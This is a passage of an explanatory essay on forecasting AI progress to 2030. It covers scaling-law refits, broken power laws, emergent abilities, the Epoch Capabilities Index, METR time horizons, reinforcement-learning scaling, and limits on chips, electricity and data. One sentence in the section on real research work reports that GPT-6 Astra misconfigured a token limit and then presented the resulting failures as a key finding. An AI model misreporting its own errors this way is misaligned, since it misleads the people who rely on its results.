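- Original: 406.4/15,400 + 410.7/7,720 = 0.026 + 0.053 = 0.080
- Refit: 482.01/19,700 + 2085.43/98,100 = 0.025 + 0.021 = 0.046

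The original leaves about 1.7 times as much reducible loss as the refit (1.9 times with the rounded constants), and nearly all of the difference comes from the data term. Someone using the original would therefore expect considerably more benefit from scaling beyond that point.

At the scales that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for the fit, the two versions are hard to tell apart:

| Parameters and tokens | Loss, original | Loss, refit | Above the floor, original | Above the floor, refit |
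|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 billion | 2.978 | 2.986 | 1.284 | 1.169 |
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.837 | 0.713 |
| 10 billion, 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.412 | 0.314 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| 2.2 trillion, 44 trillion | 1.773 | 1.863 | 0.080 | 0.046 |

In the last row, the original fit predicts a total loss of 1.773, which is below the refit's floor of 1.817. If the refit is right, no amount of compute could lower the loss to 1.773 with that recipe and text.

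The refit clearly fits better, but its floor is also uncertain. The floor's standard error is 0.03, about two-thirds of the reducible loss left in the last row. When Besiroglu and colleagues put back the five omitted runs, which are 2% of the data, the floor rose to 1.89. That increase is larger than all the loss that scaling could still remove under the refit.

The advice on how to split compute between model size and training data was much more reliable. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while the original formula implied about 70. But at 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit's 80% range is 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

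### Broken power laws

All of these fits assume that the exponents stay the same at every scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, dropped that assumption. They use a formula in which one power law passes smoothly into another. With a single break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or error rate, and x is whatever grows, such as data or compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at x = d. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. A small f makes the change sharp. Each further break multiplies the expression by another bracket with its own c, d and f.

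An ordinary power law can only describe an error rate that falls ever more slowly towards a floor. The broken form can also describe one that barely moves and then drops quickly, or one that rises for a while before falling again. Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken form and four simpler formulas to results at smaller scales, then used each to predict results at larger scales. The broken form was the most accurate on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, and no other formula was best on more than 14% of either.

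The advantage was much smaller for the pretraining loss of language models. In five tests, an ordinary power law with a floor missed the larger runs by 0.03% to 0.17%, while the broken form missed them by 0.04% to 0.10%. Leaving out the floor raised the error to between 0.6% and 1.7%, so estimating the floor mattered far more than allowing for breaks.

The formula can't predict a sharp break before the data reach it, because the runs before the break contain almost no information about d, c₁ or f. With c₁ = 1 and f = 0.1, the bracket lowers the prediction by only 0.01% at half of d, which is too little to detect among the random differences between training runs. At twice d, it lowers the prediction by 50%.

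Caballero and colleagues found this limit when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only from runs that went up to at least 720. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging infinitely many runs, they still needed data up to 415. Repeating small experiments therefore doesn't solve the problem if the curve bends beyond the largest of them.

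*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a newer formula for several quantities that grow together. The formula extrapolated accurately to tenfold increases in more than one of them at once. That is useful for planning the next model, but a forecast for 2030 has to extrapolate much further.

### Trends that bent or reversed

The best-known reversal is double descent, in which performance on new data gets worse and then improves again as models get larger. Caballero and colleagues give the example of small translation models, whose loss on unseen text rose over part of the range as the models became wider. Double descent tends to occur when a model becomes just large enough to memorise its training set. Pretraining has mostly avoided it because models train on most of their text only once or a few times.

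*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again, to show why relying on a single fitted curve is risky. A curve fitted before a reversal gives one prediction, with no indication that the trend might change. The paper's method produces a range of possible continuations. This makes the uncertainty visible, although the range still depends on which curve shapes the researchers thought plausible beforehand.

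*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested formulas that predict a model's accuracy on particular tasks. The formulas did worse the more a new model's training differed from that of the models used to fit them, and they failed badly on new network designs. Broken power laws had the same problem. A neural network trained to predict accuracy curves did better, even on tasks it had not seen.

Caballero and colleagues point out that the method that works best at small scale is often not the best at large scale, so a company that chooses its method from small training runs alone may choose the wrong one.

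These cases involve task scores, very small datasets or changes in the method. None shows a break in the pretraining loss of a large language model trained with a fixed recipe and plenty of fresh text. This is mild evidence that the loss is unusually predictable, but few people outside the leading companies can check this at the largest scales.

### Does a long record make a break unlikely?

Many forecasters argue that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and will therefore probably hold for a few more. A simple calculation shows how much support this gives. Suppose a law has held for k orders of magnitude, and today's position is equally likely to be anywhere along the full range over which it holds. The chance that it lasts for at least m more orders is then

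k/(k + m)

The estimate depends heavily on which record one counts. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 covered about ten orders of magnitude of compute, and setting k = 10 gives the law a 77% chance of holding for three more orders and a 71% chance for four. Researchers have tested one particular recipe over only four orders, and counting only those gives a 50% chance for another four.

Successful advance predictions, such as those for GPT-4 and Delphi, are better evidence for extrapolating a scaling law than the length of its record, because in both cases the law could have failed but held. It also helps that no theory predicts a break in the next few orders of magnitude in particular.

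But there are several reasons to discount this argument. Companies have more reason to publish a successful prediction than a failed one. Tiny models account for most of the ten orders of magnitude on a typical chart, so the record is weak evidence about conditions that arise only at the largest scales, such as a shortage of fresh text. Researchers have also repeatedly changed the training recipe and refitted the constants since 2017, so the record supports the general form of the law more than any particular set of constants. The original Chinchilla fit and the refit have the same form, but they give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall.

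If the training recipe stays stable and there is enough good text, it seems reasonable to give the scaling law for pretraining loss a 70% to 80% chance of holding for three or four more orders of magnitude of compute. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, so four orders of magnitude would take until about the end of 2030. But part of that growth comes from companies improving their recipes, and a law fitted to one recipe can't predict those improvements.

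### Compute and calendar time

A scaling law relates loss to compute. Forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 need a date, so many of them extend a trend over calendar time instead. That trend depends on the scaling law, but also on how fast spending grows, how much chips, data and methods improve, and when each company decides to train and release its models. A change in any of these other factors can bend the trend, even if the scaling law still holds.

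For example, suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154), as in the Chinchilla formula. If compute grows tenfold a year, this part of the loss falls by 30% a year. If growth slows to threefold, it falls by only 16%. Yearly progress has nearly halved, even though all the points still lie on the same curve when loss is plotted against compute.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a break in OpenAI's losses in February 2026. That break is in the trend over calendar time, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures needed to tell whether the scaling law changed too. A trend over time also depends on training data and model recipes, which Patel and Han found had improved at different rates, and improvement in either could slow down.

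Trends in measured ability have changed slope too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from about the time reasoning models appeared, when companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. But on one of its four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, progress followed a single straight line throughout. Epoch AI suggests that the new methods helped less on WeirdML because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

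A trend for the industry's best model is further complicated because it combines results from different companies. In nostalgebraist's analysis, the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 reflected OpenAI's own acceleration, because OpenAI's models led during that period. The industry trend can also bend when a faster-moving company overtakes the leader, even if no company has changed its pace.

### A checklist for extrapolations

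1. **Range covered.** Compare the range of compute in the fit with the distance to the forecast, both in orders of magnitude. A fit that covers three orders and extrapolates by one is much safer than one that covers three and extrapolates by five. Check that the largest runs are numerous enough to reveal a bend.
2. **Held-out prediction.** Find out whether anyone used the law to predict a larger run *before* seeing its result, and at what distance. If nobody has, hide the largest runs, refit the law and predict them. Errors that all fall on the same side, or grow steadily with scale, suggest that the curve is already bending.
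3. **Uncertainty in the floor.** Refit the law with several plausible floors and look at the spread of the forecasts. If the uncertainty in the floor is about as large as the remaining reducible loss, as with Chinchilla at 1,000 times the compute, the law can't say how much further scaling would help.
4. **Constancy of recipe and data.** Check that the runs share the same network design, tokenizer, mixture of text and tuning procedure, and that the forecast assumes them too. If the horizontal axis shows dates instead of compute, the recipe has almost certainly changed along the way, and the forecast needs separate estimates for compute, data and methods.

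## Translate training loss into abilities

Even if we could forecast the loss in 2030 perfectly, we still wouldn't know what a model with that loss could do. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens, such as commas and the second halves of long words, have little to do with whether the model can solve a problem. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token, and a better model raises that token's probability from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002. That is a small fraction of the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's record, yet the better model usually solves a problem that the earlier one usually failed.

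### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then scores rose steeply. If many abilities arrive like this, a dangerous one could appear with little sign of it in the training loss beforehand.

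Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only when the whole answer exactly matches the correct one, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. When the three researchers rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

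A hypothetical 50-step task shows how this happens. The model has to get every step right, its errors are independent, and each new generation halves the error rate per step.

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 94% | 53% |
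| 6 | 99.4% | 97% | 73% |

Each generation improves per-step accuracy by less, from 10 points at first to less than 1, but success on the 50-step task goes from almost never to more than half the time between the second generation and the fifth. The change is smooth on a logarithmic scale, where the negative logarithm of the 50-step success rate roughly halves with each generation. This trend is hard to measure, though, because a first-generation model succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts and would almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

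This fits METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which describes real agents that struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But real agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If a third-generation model learned to repair half of its errors, its success on 50 steps would rise from 8% to 28%, even if it got no more steps right the first time. A measure of accuracy per step would miss that improvement.

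Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average *logarithm* of the success rate, an approach in line with Schaeffer's argument. OpenAI also acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of judging past decisions fairly, larger models had done progressively worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

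Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scores on several tests stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below about 2.2, whatever the model's size. The threshold remained when they used a smoother scoring rule, which counts against the view that sudden improvements come only from how tests are scored. Pachocki's remark that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 also ties an ability to a loss threshold, but it is based on one company's models.

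Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the jumps reported in 2022. This is only partly reassuring, because people who use AI usually need the whole program to run or the whole proof to be correct. A forecaster could calculate when models would manage a task if they knew how many steps it had and how fast the accuracy per step was improving, but nobody knows either number for a task such as directing a research programme.

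### Merging benchmarks into one number

Since loss can't be converted directly, forecasters mostly follow measures of ability and extend those. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks using a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests, as long as the models have enough tests in common. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 gets 130 and GPT-5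 gets 150.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it. Epoch estimates that scores at the frontier are rising by 16.6 points a year.

The index's main weakness is that its points have no meaning outside the scale. A rise from 130 to 140 equals one from 164 to 174 only because Epoch chose this curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale. Extending the trend to the end of 2030 gives a score of about 240. No one can say what a model with that score could do, or whether it would be superintelligent, because the index has never been linked to either.

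A single number also can't show how a model's abilities differ. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but in software engineering it gave Astra 164 and Fable 167. The scores also change between issues of the newsletter. An October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than Lee had. Two points is about six weeks of progress at the current rate, so small differences between models mean little.

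### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon has a unit that anyone can understand. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks METR has to estimate.)
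2. Have the model attempt each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If h is that length and t is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s), where s sets how steeply the chance falls as t increases. The horizon is measured in human time, not the model's working time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

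*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts how the best measured horizon rose in early 2026 from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year and quickly judged that too low. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

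METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one work week. It also reports that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with 7 months in METR's original 2025 estimate.

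The doubling time makes a large difference over four years. Starting from 40 hours in late November 2026, a 7-month doubling time gives a horizon of about two and a half working years by the end of 2030, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 250 working years. Nobody can time a person doing a 250-year task, so a horizon that long would lose the link to measured human work that made the measure attractive.

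Equal increases in human hours don't represent equal gains in ability. If they did, the 7-hour step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger gain than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which had reached only 5 hours. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, but equal multiples of human time still don't represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. It found that tasks hardly got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

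The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

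Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR's software tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agents it tested did considerably worse when people judged the work as a whole.

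Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is huge. Naam estimates from ECI scores that the best model of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. The horizons for real work, based on data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on their own staff's work, are only about 12 and 9 minutes. The METR estimate is 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's. When Naam compares the same models on METR's tasks and real work, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

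Part of the gap could come from real tasks that are impossible, for example because a request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant error rate per step, as in the 50-step example, this shortens the horizon about 3.7-fold. If 19% are impossible, the horizon shortens 18-fold. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to a few impossible tasks, but almost a fifth of all tasks would have to be impossible to explain most of Naam's ratio. The rest probably reflects real difficulty with messy work.

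### Gains that leave the loss unchanged

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the ECI, which is equal to about 16 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. OpenAI got most of that gain by training the model to reason and letting it think for longer.

To estimate how large this kind of gain is in general, Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

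If the estimate carries over to the leading companies, the kind of limit on loss Pachocki has in mind would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. Open developers can improve a model at a given loss by training on the outputs of stronger closed models, and the leading companies cannot do the same. But a company that could not lower its loss would put more effort into other improvements. The sample also begins after reasoning models had arrived, so it misses the gain from their introduction. The step from GPT-4o to o3 took about 11 months, a rate of 24 points a year at a fixed loss, more than three times Ivanov's 6.9. A forecast based on Ivanov's rate assumes that no comparable invention arrives by 2030.

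### Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own, and their shape is different. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how success rates grow with training. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling fitted best:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

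Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which training has produced half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the second half well.

Suppose a model starts at a 30% success rate, has a ceiling of 70% and reaches the halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. Its success rate is 34% after 100 GPU-hours, 50% after 1,000, 66% after 10,000 and 69.6% after 100,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds about 16 points, and the next tenfold increase adds about 3. A forecaster who saw only the steep middle of the curve would greatly overestimate that last gain. But the ceiling depends on the model and training method. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling, and that some changes of method raised the ceiling while others only made the model approach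 it faster. A company can therefore keep improving its results by switching to a model or method with a higher ceiling.

Letting a model think longer is a third way to use compute. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI showed that the accuracy of its o1 model on a hard school mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute it used for thinking. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts, which used 64 times the compute, raised its score by 9 points to 83%. Using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

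Extra attempts help much more when a computer can check the answers. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one correct answer. A perfect checker would find that answer whenever it exists, so the success rate would also be 87%. Without a checker, there is no reliable way to pick out the correct answers, which on average make up only two of the 100.

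Reinforcement learning began with a very small share of the compute budget, so companies could increase it quickly for a while. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, therefore argued that the fast doubling since 2024 was temporary. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the budget. Progress had already disappointed ryan_greenblatt (2025), who wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but that large increases in reinforcement learning had not brought very large jumps.

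The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months. The argument could still be right, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly that year, which could have made up for weaker gains elsewhere. But the continued pace gives forecasters little reason to assume that progress stops when one of the three methods levels off.

### How general is the acceleration?

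Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it tested (ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), but not on WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. For the three measures that sped up, two straight lines described the record best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

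The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up at all. The contrast with WeirdML is weak evidence for this, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures could also share a measurement error. Test designers introduced many multi-step benchmarks at about the time reasoning models appeared, and if the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress would look like an acceleration.

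Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on whether the pace changed once or will keep changing. We can't tell which from Epoch's data, because on each single measure, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well as the two straight lines.

### Famous proofs and ordinary research work

AI abilities in late 2026 are very uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. After the proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's AI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. The written proof is 1,147 pages long.

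Epoch has been testing whether AI can do its employees' work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The three researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

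None of the six models in the November round met the standard on any task either, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on ECI, so the index evidently misses something that matters in this work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. METR's new tests had a similar result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

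The proofs show that training on human text and human-made problems does not limit AI to human-level ability, which removes one common reason for thinking superintelligence is impossible. They are weaker evidence of how close it is, because a famous open problem comes with an exact statement and a proof checker, and a company can set thousands of agents to work on it. Deciding which experiment is worth running has none of these advantages. A superintelligence would have to excel at that too, and in November 2026 the best models were worse than a good employee at several ordinary tasks.

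It is harder to say how long that will last. Suppose a model must meet ten independent requirements to pass an Epoch task. If it meets each one 65% of the time, it passes 1.3% of the time. At 82% per requirement it passes 14% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time. Models could therefore go from failing nearly every task to passing most of them within a year or two, as in the 50-step example. Epoch has already handed one job, making basic charts, to AI because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. However, the requirements are not really independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easy ones first, which would make progress on the last few percentage points much slower. A model that passed every task would also only have matched the staff of one research organisation, and Epoch's graders would need a different test to tell whether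 it was better than those staff.

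## Estimate how much compute, data and money can grow by 2030

A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with more compute and data, but companies still have to obtain them. Companies need chips, electricity to run them, text to train on and money, and any of these could run short before 2030.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the usual starting point. It examines whether the compute used in the largest training runs could physically keep growing about fourfold a year. If it did, the largest runs would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4.

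The study looked at four constraints. For chips and electricity, it projected the supply in 2030, assumed that one company could get 10% to 40% of it, and calculated how many operations this would allow in a training run lasting two to nine months.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity (linked sites across the US) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
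| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. Before each adjustment of the parameters, signals have to pass through every layer of the network and back, and larger models need more adjustments one after another. Beyond some point, adding chips can't shorten a training run.

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that electricity would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. It expected such a run to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and did not forecast that anyone would pay for it. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, also found that the trends could continue. *AI in 2030* named investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons the pace might change.

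### The largest runs and sites

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six). The largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run today is probably well above this, because time has passed since that release and the leading companies mostly keep their figures secret. Seventeen months of growth at fivefold a year would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

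The capacity of the largest data centre gives a rough check on the estimate that the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2024. If the whole site ran for 100 days at a third of its peak speed, it would do about 6 × 10^27 operations. The estimate is therefore plausible, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

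The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site should then reach 2 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million around January 2028. Companies can also link several sites for one training run, but this is still uncommon.

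Longer training runs have also contributed to compute growth, but that contribution will soon end. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, partly because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, removing it reduces fivefold growth to 5^(2/3), or about 2.9-fold.

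### Chips

The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Since one company might get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million by 2030.

The industry is well ahead of that schedule. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of them that year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If that rate holds through 2026, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year. It would then reach 100 million during 2027, even if sales grew only 1.5-fold that year.

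In 2024 the bottlenecks in AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Both can still delay deliveries, but more powerful chip designs have helped manufacturers deliver more computing power despite them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

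The leading developers are also limited by how much they can increase their share of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Some time between 2028 and 2030, they would have little share left to gain, and their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

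### Electricity

To find how much power a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need, the 2024 study scaled up from Meta's Llama 3.1:

1. Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts.
2. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger.
3. Chips would be 4 times as efficient by then, less precise arithmetic would save another factor of 2, and the run would last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
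4. 5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 megawatts is about 5.6 gigawatts, which the study rounded to 6.

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the study's central projection, all AI data centres in the US would together have a power supply of about 30 gigawatts in 2030. The leading company would have a third of this and would use four-fifths of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for a single training run.

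Companies now expect to have that much power years earlier. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. OpenAI forecasts that it will have somewhere in the low double digits in 2027, while in the 2024 projection no company had 10 gigawatts until 2030.

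However, a company's total capacity is much larger than what it can use for one training run. When Epoch AI studied the question, AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). With that split, a company with 12 gigawatts could use about 4 for training, enough for roughly 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP with 2030 hardware.

Adding power supply takes longer than building a data centre. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the 2024 study allowed three to five years for a rapid expansion of gas or solar power. Most of the additional generation for 2030 therefore has to be under way by the end of 2027. If electricity limits growth in compute, it will probably do so between 2028 and 2030, once developers have used up the grid connections and generators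 they can get quickly.

### Text, repetition and synthetic data

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, with a range of 100 to 3,000 trillion. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. Villalobos and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expected developers to exhaust that stock between 2026 and 2032.

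Developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how quickly repeated text loses value. They found that up to four readings are almost as good as fresh text. In their fitted formula, U unique tokens that a model reads once and then repeats r times are worth

U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))) fresh tokens.

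Training on the same text four times (r = 3) is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Training on it ten times is equivalent to 7.8 times as much, and the limit is 16.4 times, however often the text is repeated.

FineWeb, a public web text dataset, discards about 85% of its raw text as low quality. If developers kept 15% of the 500 trillion tokens and trained on it four times, they would have the equivalent of 280 trillion tokens, close to the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6ND = 0.3 × D², so 280 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute is 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and triples every year, it would reach this text limit in roughly the first half of 2028. A developer willing to use the whole indexed web could train with about 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

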